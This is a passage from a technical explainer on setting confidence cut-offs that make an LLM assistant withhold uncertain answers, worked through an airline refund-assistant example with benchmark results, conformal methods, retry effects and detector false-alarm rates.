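For Gemini 3 Pro, the gate removed about two-thirds of the errors and one in seven of the right answers. That is a good trade if errors matter, but on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, the model's score would drop ten points. Even with the gate, no model's error rate was close to 5 percent.

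When the instructions did state the scoring, all four models declined more often as the stakes rose, but not often enough. Without the gate, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which means that fewer than 75 percent of the answers it gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90 percent at a penalty of 9. Stating a confidence target in the instructions therefore did not make these models meet it. They had no special training for the task, and SimpleQA is a hard test, so results could be better on a company's own questions.

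### Objections and later attempts

Kate Soule, who directs product management for IBM's Granite models, pointed out in remarks reported by IBM Think that a model that says "I don't know" to everything isn't useful either. The scoring rule partly addresses this, since such a model always gets zero and a good one gets more. A stronger objection is that nobody knows the right t. The preprint concedes that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which varies with the question, the application and the user, and it accepts targets that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random" as long as the instructions state them. That is reasonable for a benchmark, which only has to compare models fairly, but an airline can't choose its cut-off that way.

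Kalai and colleagues add that people seldom state a threshold when they ask a question, so a model that behaves well when given one may not do so in ordinary use. Their three outcomes also leave out useful replies that are neither a full answer nor a refusal, such as a hedged guess or a request for the booking number.

Changing the training is harder than changing the test. Developers could penalise "I don't know" less during initial training, but Santosh Vempala, a co-author of both papers, told IBM Think that this might harm overall performance, because researchers don't fully understand why the standard method works so well. Wu and colleagues tried changing the later, reward-based stage instead. They put a randomly chosen target in each prompt and applied the matching penalty, but the model's error rate hardly changed with the target.

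*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces that failure to how the training method scales rewards. The method samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses are wrong and four decline to answer. With a confidence target of 0.5, the wrong answers get a reward of −1 and the others get 0. With a target of 0.9, the rewards are −9 and 0. After scaling, the wrong answers get −1 and the others get +1 in both cases, so the training signal is the same whether an error loses one point or nine. Most groups of responses that produced any training signal had only two distinct rewards, as in this example.

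He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually shrank all the rewards at high targets during training, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1 and can otherwise outweigh everything else. With those changes, a model of 4 billion parameters did respond to the target. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased refusals from about 19 to 49 percent of questions. The accuracy of the answers given rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still 9 points short of the 90 percent requested. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) takes its title from this distinction between declining more often as the target rises and actually meeting the target.

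How closely a model can follow a target depends on the type of question. He and colleagues' larger model, with 30 billion parameters, gets only 27 percent of one set of competition maths problems right when it must answer everything, yet it met every target up to 0.9 on them by choosing well which ones to decline. On a revised version of SimpleQA, it fell short of its targets by 37 points on average. The researchers suggest that errors on such questions more often come from missing facts, which makes confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Questions to an airline's assistant are mostly about facts, so the SimpleQA result is probably the better guide unless the assistant is given the policy.

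They also trained a comparison model with RLCR, the Brier-based method described earlier. Every confidence the model output was a multiple of 0.1, which is as coarse as an exact match rate over ten samples.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) applies an error penalty to a much wider range of models. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Models answer from memory, without tools, and are told to answer only if they are confident. The score is 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions, with refusals and partly right answers counting as zero. An error therefore subtracts as much as a right answer adds, which implies a cut-off of 0.5, far more permissive than 0.95.

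At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right, including refusals, so it measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. GPT-5 had a rate of 81 percent and Claude 4.5 Haiku only 26 percent. But Haiku answered just 16 percent of the questions correctly, so about 22 percent of its responses were wrong answers. Leaving partly right answers aside, about 58 percent of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 56 percent for GPT-5. A user who sees only the released answers would find the two about equally unreliable.

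Newer models do far better. In October 2026 the benchmark moved to version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, which together with its score implies that it answered about 22 percent of the questions incorrectly, or roughly a quarter of those it answered.

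Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11 percent. This rate and its score imply that it answers about 59 percent of the questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly, and declines or only partly answers the rest. About 7 percent of its answers are therefore wrong, which is close to the 5 percent that a 95 percent target allows, even without an external gate. However, with a penalty of 19 points for each wrong answer, it would still score about −28.

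Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 4 percent. It is not among the top three on score, so it must decline or only partly answer at least about half the questions.

### The risk–coverage curve

A buyer comparing gates needs to see this trade-off at every cut-off, which a risk–coverage curve shows. It plots the error rate among released answers against coverage, the share of questions answered, as the score cut-off moves from strict to lax. A lower curve is better because it means fewer errors at the same coverage. Three points on the airline's curve can be calculated from the counts already given.

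| Answers released | Wrong | Coverage | Released error rate | Error rate among the answers just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 | 60% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 735 | 35 | 73.5% | 4.8% | 17.0% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20.0% | 62.3% |

The last column is the one to compare with the costs. If R(φ) is the released error rate at coverage φ, then φR(φ) is the share of all questions answered wrongly. Its slope, R(φ) + φR′(φ), is the error rate among the next few answers the gate would let through. Under the cost rule, the cut-off should stop falling when this slope reaches (b + c) ÷ (b + h). For h = 19, the limit is 5 percent when refusals carry no penalty, and the airline exceeds it before releasing all 735 answers.

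With a target of 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter model from He and colleagues answered roughly 55 percent of all questions correctly and 26 percent incorrectly. With a target of 0.9, it answered about 41 percent correctly and 10 percent incorrectly. Raising the target therefore reduced wrong answers by 16 percentage points and right answers by 14, so the model lost nearly one right answer for each error it avoided. The benefit is large if an error is nine times as bad as a right answer is good, but small if the two are about equal.

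The number of answers a cut-off blocks also depends heavily on the scorer. Under a 10 percent error limit, the model could answer about 50 times as many questions with one of the two Qwen-7B scores described earlier as with the other.

### Who gets the refusals

The curve averages over everyone who asks, so a stricter threshold can raise overall accuracy while lowering it for some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers on five image and text datasets. Withholding uncertain predictions raised average accuracy but often widened the gap between groups, and for some groups accuracy fell as the classifier withheld more.

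Removing doubtful answers can lower accuracy. For example, the assistant might correctly answer 60 of 100 questions about a regional fare with its own refund rule. If its confidence tends to be lower when it correctly applies the regional rule than when it wrongly applies the ordinary one, the gate might withhold 30 of the right answers and only 10 of the wrong ones. Passengers on that fare would then see 30 right and 30 wrong answers, so accuracy would fall from 60 to 50 percent, and two in five passengers would get no answer. Jones and colleagues saw this effect especially where a classifier had learned a shortcut that works for most cases but fails for a minority, as the ordinary refund rule does here.

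Their classifiers were not language models, but the same effect can occur in any model whose confident errors are concentrated in one group. There is some evidence that language has a similar effect. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that existing methods for deciding when to decline performed up to 20.5 percent worse in languages with little training text than in widely used ones. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

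A separate cut-off for each language can equalize error rates, but it may not equalize refusal rates. If the confidence score separates right from wrong answers less well in Portuguese than in English, holding both languages to 5 percent errors means refusing Portuguese speakers more often. When Jones and colleagues first trained a classifier to be about equally accurate for every group, withholding its low-confidence answers improved accuracy for all of them. An airline that can't retrain its model might narrow the accuracy gap by giving it better Portuguese documents.

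### Trying again until something passes

When an answer is blocked, many systems generate another, and passengers can prompt another by rewording the question. Retries raise coverage, but they can also let through hallucinations the threshold was meant to block, without anyone noticing.

This example assumes that the model always gets the same 70 percent of questions right and the other 30 percent wrong. The gate passes 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, and its result on each attempt doesn't depend on earlier attempts.

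| Attempts allowed | Right answers released, per 1,000 questions | Wrong answers released | Coverage | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | 60 | 69% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 693 | 108 | 80% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 699 | 146 | 85% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 700 | 202 | 90% | 22.4% |
| 10 | 700 | 268 | 97% | 27.7% |

Nearly all the right answers pass the gate within two attempts. Later attempts mostly give wrong answers another chance to pass, and the error rate eventually returns to the 30 percent the model would have without a gate. To let through no more than 20 percent of wrong answers over five attempts, the gate would have to pass only 4.4 percent of them on each attempt.

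The harm from retries depends on the assumption that the checker makes a fresh decision each time. If the checker always gives identical text the same score, it will block the same wrong answer all five times, and retries do no harm. A score based on sampling varies between attempts, and so does any score if the model rewords its answer. Real systems probably fall somewhere between repeating the same decision and making a fresh one.

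Retries are also less harmful when the model is inconsistent. If every attempt at every question had a 50 percent chance of being right, the same gate would release 45 right answers for every 10 wrong ones on each attempt, and the error rate would stay at 18 percent however many attempts it allowed. The rate climbs in the table because most retried questions are ones the model gets wrong. Developers should therefore measure errors in the answers users receive after any retries.

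### Handing withheld answers to staff

Staff can also take over when a reply falls below the cut-off. The airline's gate would send them 265 of every 1,000 replies, 100 of them already correct. At four minutes each, the 265 replies would take nearly 18 hours to handle.

Staff make mistakes too, particularly when a draft is fluent. Suppose they approve all 100 right drafts but also approve one in five of the 165 wrong ones, correcting the rest. That adds 33 errors to the 35 that the gate released, so 6.8 percent of all 1,000 passengers get a wrong answer. This is much better than the 20 percent without a gate, but it misses a 5 percent target. To meet that target, staff could approve no more than 15 of the 165 wrong drafts, or 9 percent.

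Hiding the draft from the agent may help. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) gave people wildlife conservation cases that an AI system had declined to decide. Participants judged more accurately when they were told that the system had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction. That task was very different from customer service. Agents who can't see the draft will also take longer over the 100 replies that were already right. An airline could test both arrangements on its own queue.

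The best cut-off also depends on how long passengers wait for an agent. On a quiet day an agent picks up at once, withholding an answer gains 0.6, and the rule gives a cut-off of 0.98. If a storm grounds the fleet and each refusal leaves a passenger waiting for hours, withholding loses 8 and the best cut-off drops to 11 ÷ 20, or 0.55. The airline would then do better to release answers it would normally withhold, provided the scores remain accurate for the unusual questions a storm brings.

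*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes an alternative for answers made up of several claims: showing the whole answer and highlighting the low-confidence claims. A passenger would see "30 days" marked as doubtful next to an unmarked payment time, and could check the deadline herself. This would save staff time only if passengers notice the highlight and know where to check.

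## Setting the cut-off from labelled examples

An airline that will accept errors in 5 percent of its released answers has to find the cut-off score that meets that target. It can estimate that score from a tuning set, a sample of questions whose answers its staff have graded.

### Sorting and counting

The simplest procedure has four steps.

1. Collect questions that passengers really asked, run each through the assistant, and have staff grade every answer right or wrong.
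2. Score the answers and sort them from most to least confident.
3. Go down the list and work out, at each point, what share of the answers so far is wrong.
4. Set the cut-off at the lowest score where that share still meets the target.

Suppose the airline grades 200 answers and finds 40 of them wrong. A higher score means a safer answer. The table shows four possible cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Released | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound, 95 percent confidence |
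|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 0.96 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| 0.93 | 140 | 5 | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| 0.90 | 160 | 8 | 5.0% | 8.8% |

If every looser cut-off has an error rate above 5 percent, the procedure picks 0.90 and releases 80 percent of the answers.

That choice is probably optimistic. A cut-off with a true error rate of 8 percent would let through 8 or fewer errors in 160 answers about one time in ten. The procedure also tries every cut-off on the same 200 answers and keeps the loosest one that passes, which favours cut-offs where the sample happened to contain few errors. The error rate on new questions will therefore tend to be higher.

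The last column uses the binomial bound described earlier. Only the cut-off of 0.98 has a bound below 5 percent, and it releases 30 percent of the answers instead of 80 percent. The bound accounts for luck at one cut-off but not for a search over several. If the airline compares five cut-offs, it can require 99 percent confidence at each, so that the five chances of a mistake add up to at most 5 percent. But then even a cut-off with no errors needs at least 90 released answers to pass, and no cut-off in the table passes.

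Two other methods account for the search with a smaller statistical penalty. The airline can list its candidate cut-offs before it sees any grades, test each at 95 percent confidence from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. It then uses the last cut-off that passed, which is 0.98 in the table. Or it can choose a cut-off on one half of the graded answers and test only that cut-off on the other half.

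For a cut-off fixed in advance, it takes at least 59 released answers, all correct, to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 5 percent. If the true rate were 5 percent, the probability of 59 correct answers in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. The test needs 93 answers if one is wrong, 124 if two are wrong, and 181 if four are wrong. The airline has to choose the sample size beforehand, because if it kept grading until the numbers looked good, it would again be selecting for lucky results.

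A good gate is most likely to fail the smallest test. A gate with a true error rate of 2 percent has a 30 percent chance of passing the 59-answer test, which allows no errors, and about a 70 percent chance of passing the 181-answer test, which allows four.

### Geifman and El-Yaniv's search

Geifman and El-Yaniv used the bound to search for a cut-off automatically. Their algorithm sorts the m graded examples by confidence and tries a cut-off in the middle. If the upper bound on the released error rate is below the target, it tries a looser cut-off, and otherwise a stricter one. It repeats this ⌈log₂ m⌉ times, halving the range each time. To account for testing several cut-offs, it divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, by the number of steps. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, each of the ten steps is allowed a 0.005 chance of failure. At that level, even if none of the released answers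 is wrong, there must be at least 104 of them for the bound to fall below 5 percent.

The algorithm returns a cut-off and a bound b. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the tuning set, the released error rate is at most b. This guarantee holds only if the tuning examples are independent draws from the population the gate will be used on.

They tested it on image classifiers, with δ set at 0.001 and a target error rate of 5 percent. On pictures from ten categories, the gate let through answers for 96 percent of the test images, and 4.9 percent of those answers were wrong. On pictures from 100 categories, a harder task, it let through answers for 44.5 percent, and 4.1 percent of those were wrong. In every test they report, the error rate stayed below the bound. The tuning sets had about 5,000 pictures each, far more than an airline is likely to grade by hand.

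Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, object that the halving search may not find a cut-off that meets the target. A stricter cut-off can raise the released error rate, for example when some of the most confident answers are wrong, and the search can then move in the wrong direction. The bound b is still valid for the cut-off that the search returns, so a developer can check that b is below the target before using that cut-off.

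### Removing doubtful claims

Conformal prediction methods replace the binomial bound with an argument about ranks. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use them to remove doubtful claims from an answer instead of withholding all of it.

They had GPT-4 write an answer and split it into claims. In their best version, GPT-4 then wrote five more answers to the same question, and each claim's score was the number of those answers that repeated it. Claims with higher scores were treated as safer. Next they graded every claim in the tuning set and found, for each question, the lowest cut-off that removes all the false claims. If the highest-scoring false claim appeared in three of the five extra answers, that question needs a cut-off above three.

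With n tuning questions, the method sorts these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and chooses number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the permitted error rate. For 99 questions and α = 0.05, that is the 95th. The cut-off that a new question needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places relative to the other 99, so there is a 95 percent chance that the 95th is high enough. The system removes every claim that scores below the chosen cut-off and has GPT-4 merge the rest into a new answer.

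The method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − α, that the reference source supports every claim left in the answer. This probability is an average over tuning sets as well as new questions. The guarantee assumes that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so a new question could just as well have been one of the tuning questions. An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so if the method empties 30 percent of the answers at α = 0.05, up to 7.1 percent of the others may contain a claim the source does not support.

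For α = 0.05, this method needs only 19 tuning questions, not 59, because its guarantee is weaker. With 19 questions, it uses the highest of the 19 cut-offs. Averaged over all the tuning sets an airline might have drawn, at least 95 percent of answers will be free of false claims. But the chance that the airline draws a tuning set whose cut-off leaves fewer than 95 percent of answers free of false claims is 0.95¹⁹, or 38 percent. With 59 questions and the highest cut-off, that chance falls to 4.8 percent, the same figure as in the binomial test.

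The worse the original answers are, the more claims have to be removed. Mohri and Hashimoto used 50 questions from each of three datasets. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies had no false claims, and raising that share to 80 percent meant removing about half of the claims. On questions typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points, and on maths problems removing a tenth raised it by about as much. The share of fully correct answers varied considerably with the choice of tuning questions, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across random splits of the data. GPT-4 is now old, and a model that makes fewer errors should lose fewer claims.

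An answer can pass this filter and still not answer the reader's question. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four men with that name and said it couldn't tell which one was meant. The filtered version described only the blues singer Sleepy John Estes. The description was accurate, but a reader who wanted the football player would learn nothing useful and no longer see that the name was ambiguous.

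Reasoning raises a similar problem, because the filter can remove a step but keep the correct conclusion that it led to. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, a 2025 follow-up, takes up this weakness and notes that Mohri and Hashimoto treat it as sufficient to check each claim against the truth separately.

### Refusing the whole answer

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply conformal methods to the kind of gate the airline uses, which releases or withholds the whole answer. Their system takes the model's most likely answer and samples ten others at a temperature of 0.9. The model then judges how many of the ten agree with the first, and that number is the score. The rule picks the lowest cut-off at which

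(wrong answers released + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of tuning questions. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next question as if it were already an error.

The guarantee is that the chance of releasing a wrong answer to a new question is at most α, again averaged over tuning sets and exchangeable questions. Because this rate is calculated over all questions, including the ones the system refuses, it can never rise as the cut-off gets stricter, which avoids the problem with the halving search. But at α = 0.05, the guarantee is weaker than one that at most 5 percent of released answers are wrong. A system that answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 49 of them wrong would pass, although almost half of the answers users see are wrong.

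The airline's gate released 35 wrong answers in a test of 1,000 questions, so the rule would let the airline loosen the cut-off until the gate released 49. If the gate then released 770 answers in total, 6.4 percent of them would be wrong.

The refusal rate can vary widely when the tuning set is small. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Gemini Pro, a model from 2023, on puzzles that list sightings of a person and ask when that person could have visited a place. The table shows results for α = 0.1, averaged over ten random tuning sets of each size. The second row follows from the formula.

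| Tuning questions | 10 | 15 | 20 | 100 | 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the rule allows | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 319 |
| Refused, agreement score | 10% | 50% | 12% | 15% | 12% |
| Refused, sequence probability | 21% | 60% | 42% | 33% | 22% |

Going from 10 to 15 tuning questions makes the rule stricter, because the cut-off must produce no errors in a larger sample. At 20, the rule allows one error and refusals fall again. With plenty of tuning questions, the agreement score leads to about half as many refusals as the probability score for the same guarantee. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores performed about equally well. Without the extra 1, the cut-off sometimes missed the target when the tuning set was small.

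An airline that wants assurance for its own tuning set, rather than for the average one, can add a margin. Under one general formula in the paper, a cut-off tuned to α = 0.05 on 1,000 questions keeps the rate of wrong releases below 8.8 percent with 95 percent confidence. Bounds designed for right-or-wrong grades are tighter.

All these figures also depend on how the answers were graded. For the puzzles, Gemini Pro compared each answer with the reference. In 100 pairs checked by hand, it had marked four wrong answers as correct. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate that the true error rate could therefore be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one, a gap as large as the airline's whole error target. Mohri and Hashimoto graded their claims themselves, after finding extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies.

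### Limiting false alarms

A developer may care more about how many good answers the gate blocks. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, set a limit on false alarms while combining several scores, on all of which high means suspect. Their tuning set contains only prompts that the model answers reliably. For each score, they compute a p-value for the new prompt:

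p = (1 + number of tuning prompts that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + n)

A small p means that the score is unusually suspicious for a prompt the model can handle. Flagging a prompt whenever any of K scores has p below 0.1 would produce too many false alarms, because each score adds another chance of one. So the method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and flags the prompt if, for some j, the j-th smallest is at most

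αj ÷ (K(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K))

Here α is the permitted false-alarm rate and ε is a safety margin for small tuning sets. With three scores, α = 0.1 and no margin, the limits are 0.018, 0.036 and 0.055. A prompt with p-values of 0.030, 0.035 and 0.20 gets a flag because the second value is below the second limit, even though no single p-value is low enough to trigger a flag on its own.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of a large enough tuning set, the method is guaranteed to flag at most a share α of the prompts that the model answers reliably. This is stronger than a guarantee that holds only on average over tuning sets, but the researchers concede that a set large enough for the theory can be hard to obtain. In most of their tests, the model answers a prompt "reliably" if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers overlap sufficiently with the wording of the reference answer, so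 the limit applies to prompts and not to single answers.

It also places no limit on misses, so the researchers had to measure them. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the combined test caught between 72 and 90 percent of the prompts likely to produce hallucinations, across four open models and three datasets. It did better than each individual score in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, though sometimes only barely. Its main advantage is that it protects against relying on a score that fails badly. On trivia questions with Mistral 7B, a score based on overlapping words had an AUROC of 0.86 but caught no hallucinations at that false-alarm rate.

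If the airline's gate blocked 10 percent of right answers and caught 75 percent of wrong ones, it would release 720 right and 50 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, an error rate of 6.5 percent.

The table applies each method's measure to the airline's original gate, treating every answer as a single claim.

| Method | What it limits | Airline's gate |
|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | wrong answers, as a share of released answers | 35 ÷ 735 = 4.8% |
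| Mohri and Hashimoto | answers left with a false claim, as a share of all questions | 35 ÷ 1,000 = 3.5% |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | wrong answers released, as a share of all questions | 35 ÷ 1,000 = 3.5% |
| Li and colleagues | false alarms, as a share of what the model gets right | 100 ÷ 800 = 12.5% |

A supplier who promises "5 percent, guaranteed" could mean any of these. Each is a rate over the whole mix of questions, so none of them covers a particular passenger or topic. Sometimes no workable cut-off exists, whatever the method, as with the biomedical answers that Phillips and colleagues studied.

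### When the questions change

In most of these experiments, the tuning and test questions came from the same dataset, so the assumption that they resemble each other held by design. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when it doesn't hold. They tested 19 scores on Llama-3-8B and 16 of them on GPT-4o-mini, because the other three need access to the model's internals. They tuned each cut-off on 500 questions and tested it on 1,000 others, repeating everything five times. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), NaturalQA (Google searches) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

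They measured average recall error. For a target recall, such as catching 80 percent of hallucinations, they found the cut-off that achieves it on the tuning set, then measured its recall on the test set. The error is the gap between the target and the test-set recall, averaged over every target from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. It is 0 if the cut-offs transfer perfectly and about 0.5 at worst, when a gate flags everything, or nothing, whatever the target.

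The table gives the error for seven of the scores on test questions from TriviaQA. MARS is a token-probability score that gives more weight to the words that answer the question. Eccentricity measures how far apart sampled answers are in meaning. LARS is a small model trained to predict correctness from the question, the answer and its token probabilities.

| Score | Llama-3-8B, tuned on TriviaQA | NaturalQA | GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini, tuned on TriviaQA | NaturalQA | GSM8K |
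|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
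| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 |

For Llama-3-8B, P(True) and semantic entropy each have an error of 0.035 when the tuning and test questions are both trivia. When the tuning questions are maths problems instead, the error rises to 0.073 for semantic entropy and to 0.255 for P(True), about halfway to the worst possible result. A developer who tested only on the kind of question used for tuning would miss this difference.

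Moving the cut-off the other way, from trivia to maths, gave similar results. On Llama-3-8B, the error rose from 0.022 to 0.260 for P(True) and from 0.020 to 0.068 for semantic entropy. The largest error in the study, 0.395, was for LARS on GPT-4o-mini. LARS had been trained on questions from all three datasets, so training a scorer on a topic doesn't remove the need to tune its cut-off there. Only four scores had errors below 0.10 in every test: semantic entropy, MARS, Eccentricity and a variant of Eccentricity.

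Bakman and colleagues write that most scores have errors below 0.05 when the tuning and test questions are both trivia. That is true for Llama-3-8B, but for GPT-4o-mini only LARS has an error below 0.05, and several scores did slightly better with cut-offs from another dataset. One possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini makes fewer mistakes on trivia, so a 500-question tuning set contains fewer hallucinations for estimating recall.

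The measure is a limited guide for the airline because it gives the size of the error but not its direction. A cut-off with an error of 0.255 might block far too much or far too little. The measure also averages over all targets, including many that no one would choose for a gate. In a separate test of how well the scores rank answers, typing errors and earlier conversation had little effect on most scores, but some prompts made the ranking worse.

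Both models are small and date from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems, but newer results suggest that the problem persists. When a different model wrote the solutions and the cut-off stayed at 0.5, TokenHD, the 2026 token-level detector described earlier, lost more than a third of its F1 score.

Li and colleagues got more encouraging results when they merged tuning prompts from TriviaQA and from CoQA, a set of conversational questions. Performance on each dataset changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. This supports building a tuning set from several kinds of question, but the test doesn't show how the method handles a kind it has never seen, because both kinds were in the tuning set. They also claim that the diversity of the tuning set mainly affects how many hallucinations the method catches, while the limit on false alarms stays valid. The limit can stay valid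 only if new prompts that the model answers reliably get scores like those of the reliably answered prompts in the tuning set. If baggage questions get more suspicious scores than refund questions even when the answers are right, a gate tuned on refunds will raise too many false alarms on baggage.

### Changing the model, the prompt or the scorer

A cut-off applies only to the score, model and prompt it was set for. A new model may assign higher probabilities to all its tokens, right and wrong, so that far more answers pass a cut-off of 0.95. A new prompt requiring full sentences adds predictable words, which raises a length-normalised probability without making the answer more reliable. A new scorer has a new scale even if the name stays the same, as with the two tiers of Bedrock's grounding check.

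How much grading staff have to redo depends on what changed. If only the scorer changes, the airline can keep its graded answers, score them again and choose a new cut-off. If the model or the prompt changes, the old answers no longer represent what passengers will see. The airline can reuse the questions and reference answers, but the assistant has to answer the questions again and staff have to grade the new answers. A change in the refund policy also makes some reference answers wrong.

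The share of answers released is a useful warning sign because measuring it requires no grading. If it jumps from 73 to 90 percent on the day of an update, either the answers have improved or the scores have shifted, and finding out which requires grading answers. A steady share doesn't rule out a problem, since a gate can release as many answers as before with more errors among them.

Testing an existing cut-off takes less work than finding a new one. The cut-off was fixed before anyone graded the new answers, so the simple test applies: no errors in 59 released answers, or one in 93. But if the airline repeats the test after every update, each repeat gives a bad gate up to a 5 percent chance of passing. Over 20 updates, a gate with a true error rate of just over 5 percent would pass the 59-answer test at least once about 63 percent of the time.

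## How often hallucination detectors are wrong

OpenAI tested the hallucination check in its Guardrails library on 300 statements about Microsoft, Oracle and Ford. The model that judged the statements could search 15 reports the companies had filed with the US financial regulator. Half of the statements contradicted the reports or had no support in them. The other half either had support or made no claim that a document could confirm.

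The default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, has a precision of 0.789 at the cut-off where it catches 95 percent of the hallucinations. That means it flags about 142 of the 150 hallucinations, along with about 38 of the 150 sound statements, a false-alarm rate of about 25 percent. With only 150 sound statements in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 33 percent.

### The effect of the base rate

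Few assistants are wrong half the time, so suppose that 5 percent of the airline's answers contain a hallucination and that the judge has the same recall and false-alarm rate as in OpenAI's test. Among 1,000 answers, it catches about 47 of the 50 hallucinations. It also flags about 241 of the 950 correct answers, so only about one in six flagged answers contains a hallucination.

| Base rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right | Released error rate |
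|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 127 | 79% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 190 | 10 | 203 | 48% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 47 | 2 or 3 | 241 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 251 | 4% | 0.1% |

With a base error rate of 5 percent, the airline would meet a 5 percent error target without a gate. The gate lowers the error rate among released answers to about 0.4 percent but withholds 289 of every 1,000 answers.

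These rates may not apply to an airline. OpenAI chose statements that the reports clearly contradicted or did not support at all, but a passenger is more likely to get an answer that is almost right, such as the correct deadline for the wrong type of ticket. A judge would probably miss more of those errors. The false-alarm rate could rise or fall, though a short refund policy is easier to search than a set of company accounts.

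The default judge also raises more false alarms when it searches a larger document collection. At 95 percent recall, its precision was 0.851 with the 1-megabyte collection and 0.722 with the 105-megabyte one, which implies false-alarm rates of about 17 and 37 percent.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that a developer can't tune the cut-off very finely. The default judge has the same precision, 0.789, at 90 and 95 percent recall, and GPT-4.1 has a precision of 0.785 at 80, 90 and 95 percent. If a judge gave many different confidence values, its precision would normally change at least slightly between these recall levels, because a cut-off that caught fewer hallucinations would also flag fewer correct statements. Most likely, the judge gives only a few values, so moving the cut-off has no effect until it passes one of them, and that one step takes recall from below 80 percent to 95 or more.

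A higher AUROC did not always mean fewer false alarms. Of the four judges, all from 2025, GPT-5 mini had the highest AUROC (0.934, compared with 0.876 for the default), but its precision at 95 percent recall was slightly lower than the default's, at 0.770. GPT-5's precision was 0.670, which implies that it flagged nearly half of the sound statements.

### Holding false alarms to 1 percent

A developer who can't accept 25 percent false alarms can make the gate more lenient, but it will then miss more hallucinations. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) measured how many more. It tested classifiers on recognising unsafe text and on judging whether an answer agrees with a supplied passage. For the second task, hallucination detection, it used HaluBench, which combines six question-answering datasets. The score was the probability the model assigned to the verdict "FAIL"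 rather than "PASS". Each model gave its verdict once after writing out its reasoning and once without reasoning.

The table applies the results for Lynx-8B, an open model trained to detect hallucinations, to 1,000 answers with a base rate of 5 percent.

| Lynx-8B | False-alarm rate | Recall | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, default cut-off | 17.3% | 82.9% | 41 | 9 | 164 | 20% |
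| With reasoning, strict limit | 1% | 35.4% | 18 | 32 | 10 | 65% |
| Without reasoning, strict limit | 1% | 46.5% | 23 | 27 | 10 | 71% |

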